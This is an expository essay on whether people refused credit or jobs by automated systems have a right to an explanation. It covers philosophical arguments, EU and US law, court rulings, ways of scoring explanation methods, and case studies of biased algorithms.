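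An applicant may not know where to send an appeal. Contestability's *Before a refused applicant can contest the grounds* (2026) describes an Italian case in which someone applied for a loan through the postal company Poste Italiane and the lender, Deutsche Bank, refused it. According to the bank, Poste tells applicants only the outcome, and the credit analysis stays between the two companies. In October 2026, Italy's data protection authority fined both companies for not telling the applicant in their privacy notices that each would receive her data. The authority did not find that a model had made the decision, but an applicant who wants to check the figures behind a refusal would face the same problem and might send the request to a company that had no part in the decision.

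## The right to an explanation in ethics and law

A bank can choose whether to explain why it refused an applicant unless the applicant has a right to an explanation. Philosophers disagree about whether people have a moral right to one. Laws in the EU and the United States now require lenders to explain refusals, but they differ in what the applicant must receive.

### The argument from self-advocacy

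*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) starts from Kafka's *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest and execute Josef K. without ever telling him the charge. Something similar happened to teachers in Washington, D.C. The city used a complex, proprietary model to help decide which of them to fire, and those who were fired could find nobody to explain why.

The argument for a right to explanation has four premises:

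1. People have a strong interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to present their interests to decision makers and to pursue their goals within the rules.
2. Opaque institutions threaten this interest when they have power over people who cannot avoid them.
3. Explanations protect the interest better than other kinds of information do.
4. Decision makers can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.

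Self-advocacy includes planning around the rules, which corresponds to recourse, and getting mistakes corrected, which corresponds to contestation. It also includes having a say in what the rules are, which the loan applicant has not yet asked for. The second premise covers banks if people need credit to carry out their plans. It also applies to decisions made without computers, since an ordinary bureaucracy can be just as opaque.

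The third premise is less obvious, because evidence of unfairness might seem to be enough. Kyle Behm, the job applicant with bipolar disorder, never got an explanation, but a friend told him about his low score on the personality test, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw what the score might mean and filed a complaint. Most people don't have a relative with that legal knowledge. Someone who learns that an employer rejected them over their credit score probably won't know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that the connection is doubtful. To object, they need to know the reasons for the rule as well as the rule itself.

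Vredenburgh therefore wants decision makers to state their rules and justify them. People who want to plan also need to know what tends to cause the outcome the rules reward, such as repaying a loan, and a counterfactual explanation does not include this information.

The dilemma for the fourth premise is that an accurate explanation may be too complicated for most people, while a simple, accurate one would be expensive for a bank to write for each applicant. Vredenburgh proposes giving people a general description of the rules and free expert help in using it. For example, the Australian government looked for people who had been overpaid benefits with an algorithm that assumed they earned their income evenly over the year. Someone who earned 26,000 from six months of seasonal work would appear to have earned 1,000 every fortnight, even when they had no income. Anyone who knew about this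 assumption could spot the mistake without seeing the code.

A neural network's rules are harder to describe. Vredenburgh suggests fitting a simpler model to the network and explaining that one, but the simpler model may be wrong about how the network treats some applicants. Where the stakes are high and people are entitled to what the institution distributes, Vredenburgh would rule out decision procedures that give people no chance to learn how to meet the rules. Vredenburgh treats credit as an entitlement when discussing US law, so a bank might have to give up a model it cannot describe accurately enough.

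### Whether anyone can supply the explanations

Taylor (2024), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, agrees that explanations could help people judge whether decisions are fair and keep control of their lives, but doubts that decision makers can supply the kind these aims require. Suppose a bank refuses someone a mortgage because of a short loan history. To judge whether this is fair, the applicant needs to know why loan history counts. A long history might indicate responsible borrowing, or it might only correlate with wealth.

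One of Taylor's three objections to a right to explanation is that nobody can reliably identify which factors made the difference to a complex model's decision. This is too pessimistic about credit models with named features, because a bank can rerun the model with a different debt figure for the applicant and see whether the decision changes.

The second objection is that an automated system has no reasons to give. That is true, but Vredenburgh wants the reasons of the bank that uses the system. Taylor replies that companies often keep their reasons secret, but a right to explanation would limit that secrecy. A more serious difficulty is that nobody chose the rules a network learned, so the bank may have no reason for a particular rule except that it helped predict repayment.

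Taylor's third objection is the burden on banks, schools, hospitals and police forces, which would all have to accept far more scrutiny than anyone applied to bank managers in the past. Taylor doesn't consider this objection decisive, but it means the case for the right has to be very strong.

Taylor would rather judge automated decisions by their outcomes, for instance by checking whether a model consistently favours the rich. Such checks can reveal unfairness that no single explanation would show. But Taylor admits it is unclear how well these checks would protect individual autonomy. Good overall results also would not help an applicant whose file contains a mistake.

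### Whether the right is worth its cost

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that the most plausible versions of the right are superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to achieve their aims. They accept that an explanation is sometimes the only thing that would catch an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare to support a right. One reply is that applicants cannot know in advance whether their case is one of them. Errors in credit files support both sides. They are common, but a bank could reveal many of them by showing applicants their records, without explaining its model.

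Cordasco and Véliz accept that people have an interest in self-advocacy but deny that it can support a general right to an explanation. In a 2026 article, they argue that an explanation must be reliable and independently verifiable to be useful for self-advocacy. In some decisions, the decision maker has to discover the relevant criteria and cannot set them in advance. They argue that providing such explanations then makes the decisions less accurate, whether a person or a machine decides. They would still require explanations in some cases, on grounds of legality, fairness or trust.

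This conflict would be stronger for an employer choosing candidates from interview transcripts than it is in lending, where a readable model is often nearly as accurate as an opaque one.

Decision makers might also have a duty to explain that does not depend on the applicant's need for information. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision makers owe proper consideration to the people they judge, and that using an opaque system sometimes violates this duty. If so, a bank could wrong an applicant by using such a system, even if the applicant would never have read an explanation.

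### Whether critics hold machines to a higher standard

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people who demand transparent algorithms often apply a double standard. A loan officer who refuses an application gives reasons but doesn't describe what happened in their brain, and may not know everything that influenced them. If such reasons are enough from a person, Zerilli and colleagues see no grounds for demanding more from a machine. Karlan and Kugelberg likewise object to requiring more justification for certain automated decisions than for comparable decisions in science policy.

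Vredenburgh's argument largely avoids the charge of a double standard because it applies to human institutions too. UK employers, for example, have to give reasons for a dismissal if the employee requests them. If a loan officer's unexplained refusal also violates the right, then people and models are held to the same standard, although the right becomes more burdensome to uphold.

Giving a reason can also make people more consistent, whereas running a post-hoc method such as SHAP on a model does not change how the model treats anyone. An officer who tells one applicant that a year in the job is too short may feel some pressure to treat the next applicant the same way. This possible effect is a reason to care about human explanations even when they are incomplete.

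### Whether accuracy is enough

Buijsman (2026) argues in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that even someone who cares only about results should want explanations. In high-stakes settings a person usually makes the final decision, and an accurate model doesn't guarantee that this person will decide well. Buijsman is replying to some philosophers who argue that a sufficiently accurate system needs no explanation because what matters is getting more decisions right.

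In one experiment Buijsman cites, participants had to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of a system that was right 86 percent of the time. They were right 53.9 percent of the time with its help and 55.5 percent without it, because they usually kept their own answer when the system disagreed. People can also rely on a system too much. In a study of 181 professional recruiters, those with a tool that was 85 percent accurate put in less effort and made worse decisions than those whose tool was 75 percent accurate.

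Buijsman argues that explanations could help staff notice a model's mistakes, and help applicants and developers correct the ones staff miss. There is little evidence for the first claim. Buijsman concedes that showing people attributions or counterfactuals has generally improved their decisions little or not at all. However, a few studies found that explanations designed to make a system's answer easier to check reduced overreliance. The argument therefore supports making decisions explainable more strongly than it supports using today's post-hoc methods.

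Buijsman also accepts that an opaque model can be useful if the final decision does not depend on it. One health insurer automatically pays claims that score above a threshold and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without AI. Anyone whose claim fails can get an explanation from the employee who rejected it.

A bank could let its model approve loans but never refuse them. A loan officer would decide the remaining applications without seeing the model's scores and write down the reasons for each refusal. This would cost more, and the officer might still be influenced by knowing that the model hadn't approved them. But refused applicants would get reasons from a person who had considered their case.

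### What the GDPR requires

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" if these have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or that the person has explicitly consented to. In those cases, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and expected consequences of the processing.

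The GDPR uses the word "explanation" only in recital 71, part of its non-binding introduction, which led to a long dispute over whether the law creates a right to explanation. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in 2016 that it would. Sandra Wachter and two co-authors replied that it did not, because lawmakers had left the right out of the binding articles, and that people could get only a general description of how a system works. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, such as contesting a decision. *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design* (Loredan, 2026) reports that researchers still disagree mainly about whether the right exists.

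*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) describes national court rulings from Amsterdam and Austria that required companies to disclose only how much each factor weighed across all cases. A refused applicant could learn from this that income usually counts most, but not that their short time in the job had been decisive.

### Two judgments on credit scores

The EU's Court of Justice has since ruled in two cases about credit scores. In the first, SCHUFA (C-634/21), the German credit agency SCHUFA gave a lender a poor score for an applicant known as OQ, and the lender refused the loan. SCHUFA told OQ the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that the rules on automated decisions did not apply to it because the lender had made the decision.

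In December 2023, the court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise OQ would have had no protection, because the agency would have had no duty to explain the score and the lender would not have had the detailed information to do so. The judgment does not settle how much a bank employee must contribute to a decision made with the bank's own model for it not to count as solely automated.

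The second case, CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), began when a mobile phone company refused someone a contract costing about 10 euros a month, based on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025, the court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so that the person can understand the decision and contest it.

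The court said that neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. A bank therefore could not satisfy the GDPR by printing the 5,569 parameters of its network. The court also suggested that telling people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result might be enough, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

The suggestion leaves the bank a lot of freedom, because the court did not say which changes the bank has to mention, or how many. In the model with three conditions, the bank could tell the refused applicant about a higher income combined with more time in the job and leave out the alternative with lower debts. One true counterfactual also reveals little about the "principles" the bank applied. But if a court takes "actually applied" literally, a plausible letter or a poorly fitting LIME explanation would not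 comply, because neither would describe what the model did.

Dun & Bradstreet had also claimed trade secrecy. The court held that a company cannot simply refuse on this ground, and that national law may not automatically rule out access whenever a trade secret is at stake. The company must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides what the person may see. Eric Loomis had no such procedure when the owner of COMPAS kept its formula secret. Even with this procedure, an applicant may not get to see the model. According to Górski, authorities that balance these interests have usually allowed access to the main factors and kinds of data while protecting source code and exact parameters.

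### Credit and AI laws in the EU

A more specific rule, Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, has applied in the EU since 20 November 2026. It gives many applicants who are refused credit a right to a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the creditworthiness assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also state their point of view and request a review. The directive does not cover mortgages.

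As Górski points out, this right applies whenever the assessment *involves* automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer makes the final decision. This matters because most of the banks in the ECB's workshops said their models support human decisions. Górski also notes that the directive does not settle what counts as the "logic" of a model. It could mean anything from a list of the data used to the weight of each feature in a particular decision.

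A third right, in Article 86 of the AI Act, entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. But it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring because the Consumer Credit Directive already provides that right. Article 86 matters more to a job applicant whom a recruiter rejected after looking at a model's ranking, since the GDPR's right may not cover a decision in which a person played a real part.

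That job applicant may have to wait until December 2027 to use the right in Article 86, because in 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for the listed high-risk systems to that date. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, which suggests that the delay does not affect it. However, the Act defines high-risk systems in the same chapter as the postponed duties, so an employer could argue that nobody can use the right until those duties apply.

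### Reasons for refusal in the United States

US law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under Regulation B, a lender that turns down an application must send an adverse action notice that either gives the specific principal reasons or tells the applicant how to get them. This applies whether or not the lender used a model. The reasons must be those the lender actually considered, and it cannot just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

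In circulars from 2022 and 2023, the CFPB stated that lenders using complex models have the same duty to give reasons as other lenders, and cannot pick a reason from a standard list unless it reflects the real one. This duty comes from a statute and a regulation, so it does not depend on the circulars.

Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender can write "length of residence" in the notice without adding that it was too short. The applicant learns which factors counted but not how much each one counted, and gets no advice on what to change.

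The commentary also describes two ways to choose the reasons. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or below the average for all applicants. The two methods use different reference groups, as SHAP can, and so can lead to different notices. In the three-condition model, SHAP gives debts a value of 0 if the reference is someone the bank only just approved, but ranks them second if the reference is all eight possible applicants. A lender that chose reasons by SHAP could therefore name debts as the second reason or leave them out, and could cite the commentary for either choice.

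Colorado lawmakers tried to go further with a 2024 act on AI in important decisions. It called for telling people the principal reasons for a decision, how much AI contributed to it and where the data came from, and for giving them a chance to correct mistakes and appeal. In 2025, the state postponed the act's start date.

| Law | When it applies | What the person can get |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | solely automated decisions with significant effects | the procedure and principles actually applied to their data |
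| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | a clear explanation of the assessment, and a review |
| AI Act, Article 86 | decisions based on most listed high-risk systems, unless other EU law gives the same right | the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Regulation B (US) | refusals of credit, with or without a model | the specific principal reasons |

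An explanation can be adequate under one of these laws and inadequate under another. A counterfactual might satisfy the Court of Justice, but it can omit a main reason for the refusal, and a US notice must include the main reasons. A list of the main factors might be enough in the United States, but an applicant in the EU would learn little from it about how the bank used their data.

### Scoring the methods against the AI Act

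Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to measure how well ten explanation methods fit the Act. They gave each method marks from 1 to 5 for properties such as stability, and decided which properties each article requires. For Article 86, the score is

S = (F + R + C) / 3

F stands for faithfulness, meaning that the explanation includes all the features that influenced the output and no others. R stands for robustness, which combines stability with resistance to manipulation. Resistance gets half the weight because the researchers consider it only partly required. C measures how few features or rules the explanation contains. Each mark is divided by 5, so the highest possible score is 1.

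SHAP received 5 out of 5 for each part of faithfulness, 4 for each part of robustness and 3 for brevity, so its score is (1 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.8. The table compares this score with those of four other methods. The totals for DiCE and LIME are calculated from the published marks. RuleSHAP uses SHAP to find rules that describe a model, and DiCE is a program that generates counterfactuals.

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Score for Article 86 |
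|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Sovrano and colleagues warn that a high score does not prove compliance. The marks are judgements based on published research, not measurements. They began with estimates from ChatGPT, then reviewed and changed every one. The rankings stayed the same when they varied the legal weights by up to 0.2, but this check does not test the marks.

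SHAP's top scores for faithfulness are questionable, because it can assign a nonzero value to a feature the model ignores, as in the furniture-mover example, and a value of 0 to a feature the model uses, as with debts. If SHAP's two faithfulness scores were 3 instead of 5, its total would fall to 0.67, the same as RuleSHAP and DiCE.

Sovrano and colleagues note that Article 86 should help people exercise other rights, such as contesting the decision, but their score doesn't measure whether a method does this either. Most of the legal experts who assessed SHAP charts and other explanations of refused loans found them hard to understand. DiCE also got a low mark for stability, so an applicant who asks twice could get different advice.

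### Explanation or justification

Górski argues that no technical method can satisfy these laws on its own, because explaining how someone reached a decision is different from justifying it. A judge has to set out the facts and the relevant law and show how the conclusion follows from them, but is not expected to describe which neurons fired during the trial. A judge who relies on an expert witness cannot simply write that the expert decided, and Górski thinks a bank should not be able to justify a decision simply by citing a credit score.

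On this view, a bank that sends the refused applicant a list of weights complies with the law only formally. Górski interprets "explanation" broadly to include a legal justification, and cites guidelines that the European Data Protection Board has endorsed. Under these guidelines, decision makers should state which kinds of data they used, why these are relevant, and how they built and used the person's profile. The bank would have to explain why it considers one year in a job too short, rather than attribute that rule to the model. It would also have to say what evidence it has that time in a job affects repayment, and why the law allows it to use this information.

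Gillis and Simons, in *Explanation < Justification*, make a similar argument about the GDPR. They think the dispute over a right to explanation is misguided, and that the kind of explanation given should depend on who has to justify what to whom. A regulator who asks why the bank uses its model at all needs different information from an applicant who disputes one refusal.

A justification can be convincing without being true of the decision. The bank that refused the 65-year-old could write a sound legal argument about debts and income and never mention age, its main reason. The Court of Justice's requirement to explain what the company "actually applied" would rule this out, but enforcing it requires knowing what the model did. A justification therefore depends on a faithful technical explanation, even if the applicant never reads it.

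*Justifiability and AI* (2026) goes further than Górski and concludes that people can trust a justifiable model even if nobody can explain it. That may be reasonable when deciding whether to use the model, where its overall record is relevant. It is less convincing for a single refusal, because a justifiable model can still use a wrong debt figure.

Górski suggests that language models could eventually draft these justifications, supported by a layer of fixed rules. This would be risky unless the drafts were checked against the original explanation, because some language models often reversed the direction of a feature's effect when they put SHAP values into words.

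Even a good justification achieves little if the applicant cannot respond to it. Vredenburgh points out that an explanation cannot overturn a decision where there is no appeals process. The Consumer Credit Directive gives applicants both an explanation and the right to request a review. An applicant who learns that the bank counted debts of 12,000 can reply that they owe 2,000 and ask for a review, though the bank that refused the loan carries it out.

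## Whether explanations make decision makers accountable

A refused applicant who asks for a review depends on the bank to examine its own decision. Accountability requires somebody else who can make the bank answer for that decision. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, described accountability in 2007 as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a bank and its regulator. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and judge its conduct, and the actor may face consequences.

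A post-hoc explanation can provide a small part of what accountability requires. It can show a regulator how the model treated one application, for example that debts of 12,000 lowered the score. People at the bank have to answer for choosing the model, testing it and setting the threshold, and they may not do so unless the body questioning them has the power to insist.

### When the bank chooses the explanation

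Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that people cannot rely on post-hoc explanations even for that small part. Their argument starts from conflicting interests. A developer looking for faults in a model wants the most revealing explanation available, but a bank that expects an applicant to challenge a refusal has reason to prefer one that gives the applicant nothing to use.

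The bank also controls what goes into the explanation. It picks the method, the settings and the reference group. It also built or bought the model, and models that make the same decisions can produce different explanations. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest (a model made of many decision trees) on the same diabetes data. The models' predictions matched in 94 percent of cases, but their SHAP values could differ even for a person who received the same prediction from both. On breast cancer data, both models made few errors, but the linear model had many counterfactuals that changed a single feature and the random forest had none. Research reviewed by Günther and colleagues shows that developers can also engineer models so that the explanations look harmless.

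This control lets the bank choose from many explanations. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant when they used a common type of black-box model with the German credit data. For example, a bank could tell Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's 65-year-old applicant about debt and income and leave out age without saying anything false. An applicant who reads only about their finances has no reason to report age discrimination, so the regulator may never hear of the case.

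A regulator cannot easily say which explanation a bank should have sent an applicant. Researchers can rule out methods that ignore the model, but several of the remaining methods can give conflicting explanations, each correct by its own method's definition. The applicant cannot check any explanation without access to the model. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner with that access hardly needs the bank's explanations, because she can submit applications that differ only in age and see whether the decision changes.

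The argument is strong against letting the bank choose how to explain its decisions, but weaker against explanations in general. A regulator could prescribe the method, settings and reference group, much as accounting rules prescribe one way to value an asset when others would be defensible. The bank would still control the model, but it could no longer pick the explanation method that suited it. Explanations can also save an examiner time. If hundreds of refusal letters mention length of residence, she knows to test that factor first.

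Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that people have more reason to give honest explanations when they expect to give many, because someone may later discover a false one. A bank writes thousands of letters explaining its decisions, but whether that keeps it honest depends on whether anyone can compare them.

### How many letters it takes to check an explanation

Suppose a consumer group collects decisions and explanations from as many of the bank's applicants as it can. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, work out how many it would need. They treat an explanation as a region R of similar applications together with a simple rule g, which is supposed to match the model's decisions f inside that region. Two quantities matter:

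error = P( g(z) ≠ f(z) given that z is in R )

λ = the smallest value of P( z is in R ) for any explanation

An explanation's error is the share of people in the region it covers for whom its rule gives the wrong decision. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove roughly how many letters are needed to estimate how often a randomly drawn applicant's explanation has an unacceptably large error. The number grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the share of all applicants covered by the narrowest explanation.

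Only applicants covered by an explanation can contradict it. If a bank says it refuses everyone with an income below 35,000, and half of all applicants earn less than that, a group of applicants comparing 100 decision letters will have about 50 that could prove the explanation wrong. If an explanation covers only one applicant in a million, the group will need about a million letters to find one that could.

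The region where an explanation applies can be even smaller. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example in which any weighted-sum explanation that is wrong for less than a sixth of its region covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one person in a billion. The example is artificial, since the data lie on three nested spheres, and loan records can be much easier to audit. Anchors for Lending Club loans covered an average of 28.4 percent of cases each, so a consumer group could check them. The proof does not apply to SHAP, which does not specify a region.

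Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users cannot guarantee that such narrow explanations are true, and that an auditor needs more access to the model. The consumer group cannot choose its applicants, but an auditor who can submit invented applications could place a thousand of them inside the region an explanation covers. Even an explanation that passes this test can leave out age.

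### What exposed the faults in known cases

Many US health systems use an algorithm to pick patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores for 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. At the score that qualified patients automatically, black patients had 26 percent more chronic conditions than white patients. The algorithm predicted what a patient's care would cost, without using race. Care for black patients cost about 1,800 dollars a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Without the disparity, black patients would have made up 46.5 percent of those who qualified automatically, instead of 17.7 percent.

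An accurate explanation of one patient's score would probably have listed past costs and diagnoses, which look like sensible factors. The researchers found the fault because they had scores, bills and medical records for thousands of patients and knew what the algorithm was predicting. A version they worked on with the manufacturer, which predicted health as well as cost, reduced the disparity by 84 percent.

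The software company SAS calculated scores for Houston's teachers from their pupils' test results, and the school district used the scores to rate teachers and help decide whom to dismiss. SAS kept its formula secret, and the district did not verify the scores. The district also told teachers that it could not correct a single score without rerunning the analysis for everyone, which might change other scores. In 2017, a federal court allowed the teachers' due process claim to proceed because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were right. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that nobody could verify. An explanation listing what had lowered a teacher's score would not have helped anyone verify it.

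The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as having abused childcare benefits and demanded large repayments. Its risk model, which selected claims for checks, used lack of Dutch nationality as an indicator of risk. Parents' lawyers, journalists, the national ombudsman and members of parliament uncovered the affair over several years. The government resigned in January 2021, and the data protection authority later fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros for unlawfully using nationality data.

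The officials who checked the claims selected by the model did not learn why it had picked them. An explanation that named nationality could have alerted these officials or given parents grounds for a complaint. But the tax authority already had this information, because somebody there had put nationality into the model. Much of the harm also came from strict rules and from staff who demanded back a whole year's benefit over a small mistake, which no explanation of the model would have revealed.

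An explanation of a single decision mattered in a Finnish case. In 2018, the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled against Svea Ekonomi, a credit company that had refused a man's online application. Its scoring system gave points for sex, age, first language and place of residence, and the man would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish. This counterfactual explanation showed exactly what was wrong. It was available because the points system was simple enough to read, and it had consequences because the tribunal could forbid the practice and threaten a fine of 100,000 euros.

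All of these cases are known because somebody exposed them, so they cannot show how often explanations help. A bank that corrects a mistake after an applicant questions a letter leaves no court record. Still, the pattern matches Stewart's collection of legal cases, in which evidence of how a system behaved seemed to matter but the quality of the explanation did not.

### The firm that owes the answer and the firm that holds the evidence

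The Houston district made the decisions, but SAS had the formula. *Mobley v. Workday*, a US lawsuit over hiring software, involves a similar split between employers and their software vendor. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's tools and was rejected every time. Some rejections came within hours. The plaintiffs cite this speed, not anything an employer told them, as a reason to suspect automated screening.

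Workday replies that its customers decide whom to reject. The court nevertheless let Mobley sue Workday as its customers' "agent", finding it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional task of rejecting and advancing candidates (Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). In June 2026, the judge held that under California law an agent is liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable too (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

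The plaintiffs have had trouble getting evidence. A judge had to order Workday to list the employers that used AI to screen applicants, according to The Deep Dive's *Federal Court Orders Workday to Reveal Employers in AI Hiring Discrimination Case*. In May 2026, another judge refused to make Workday hand over its customers' data on applicants. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) attributes this largely to Workday's contract, under which the data belongs to the employers. But some subpoenaed third parties had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

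The same ruling let Workday withhold the results of its own bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday had said in a public fact sheet that it tests for bias, but the court did not think this obliged it to disclose the results. Maatman and colleagues, writing on a law firm blog for employers, advise other companies to put lawyers in charge of such tests to get the same protection. A company that follows this advice can learn that its tool disadvantages a group without the group finding out.

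More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim against Workday. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the group (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026), and the court will hear the motion on March 9, 2027. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of them, and that applicants report the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from the nearly 500 that had not. If Workday is right about this, people cannot tell from a rejection whether software scored them. In this lawsuit, a one-line notice that software had scored them would be more useful to them than a list of SHAP values.

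Lawmakers can hold the decision maker accountable regardless of who holds the evidence. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims since October 2026. Such a rule gives employers a reason to demand evidence before they buy an AI system. CDF Labor Law recommends that they negotiate rights to their applicants' scores and the results of any bias tests. A bank that buys its credit model from a supplier needs the same rights because it must explain refusals to applicants and cannot do so without the evidence.

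### Audits, published figures and human review

The three older cases offer a rough test of the alternatives to explanations. The table gives a judgement on whether each alternative would have exposed the main fault.

| Check | US health-care algorithm | Houston teachers | Dutch benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of one decision | unlikely | no | possibly, if it named nationality |
| Outside audit | yes | only with access to SAS's formula and data | yes |
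| Published accuracy figures | no | no, if nobody could verify them | only if broken down by nationality |
| Human review of single cases | no | no | no |

Audits do best, but somebody has to carry them out and look at the right thing. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly independent audit and publish the results. The main figure is

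impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 12 percent of women and 20 percent of men, the ratio for women is 0.6. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, so a missing audit does not prove a violation. The required figures cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, so even a compliant audit could have missed two of the three kinds of discrimination that Mobley alleges.

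Published accuracy figures can reassure people about a faulty system. The health-care algorithm predicted costs about equally well for black and white patients, so a table of its accuracy by race would have looked fine. The fault was using cost as a measure of need, and it became apparent only when the researchers compared the algorithm's scores with how ill patients were.

Human review did little to correct these systems. Doctors could recommend patients whom the algorithm had not selected automatically, but they corrected only a small part of the disparity. Dutch officials reviewed the claims the model selected and made matters worse. Review is better at catching a mistake in one file. If the bank recorded a debt of 2,000 as 12,000, a loan officer with the applicant's statement can see the error, while an audit of approval rates would almost certainly miss it.

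### Asking for a justification of the system

Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and Julian Savulescu propose in *Justifiability and AI* that decision makers should have to justify their use of a model instead of explaining its output. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In one of their examples, an algorithm puts a patient called Tom low in the queue for a kidney. An explanation from LIME is meant to give Tom the algorithm's motivating reason, but it only approximates that reason and cannot show whether his place is fair. To justify his place, someone would have to compare his need and chances of survival with other patients', and show that considerations such as race played no part.

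They compare this to an appeal court, which reviews the reasons a trial judge gave without asking what actually motivated the judge. They allow an exception if there is evidence of a bribe. The exception matters for loan applicants, because a bank that relies on age but cites debts in its explanation has also concealed something that could invalidate the decision. Somebody still has to test the model to detect this.

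*Justifiability and AI* gives several reasons for demanding a justification. A justification checks power by committing the decision maker to a claim that others can challenge. It can also make people stop and think about a rule, and show respect for the person refused. Babic and colleagues would require a justification when a decision allocates scarce resources or has severe consequences, and let people apply for one in less serious cases. They want humans to write the justifications, because data alone cannot settle which moral principle should prevail. They concede that an organisation could use justifications merely to placate people.

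The demand for a justification would have been awkward for some of the organisations in the earlier cases. Houston would have had to defend dismissing teachers over a score it never checked, and the Dutch tax authority would have had to defend treating foreign nationality as a sign of risk. The hospital would have had an easier time because it could have said in good faith that sicker patients cost more, which is generally true. Only the medical records showed that relying on cost treated black patients unfairly.

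Babic and colleagues give a similar example of a hospital that treats the sickest flu patients first and turns away black patients four times as often as white ones. White patients may be sicker, or doctors may be failing to recognise how ill black patients are. The rule sounds equally good either way, so the hospital has to find out which is true. Likewise, if the bank justifies the refusal by saying that people with only one year in a job repay less often, a regulator can ask for the loan records that support the claim.
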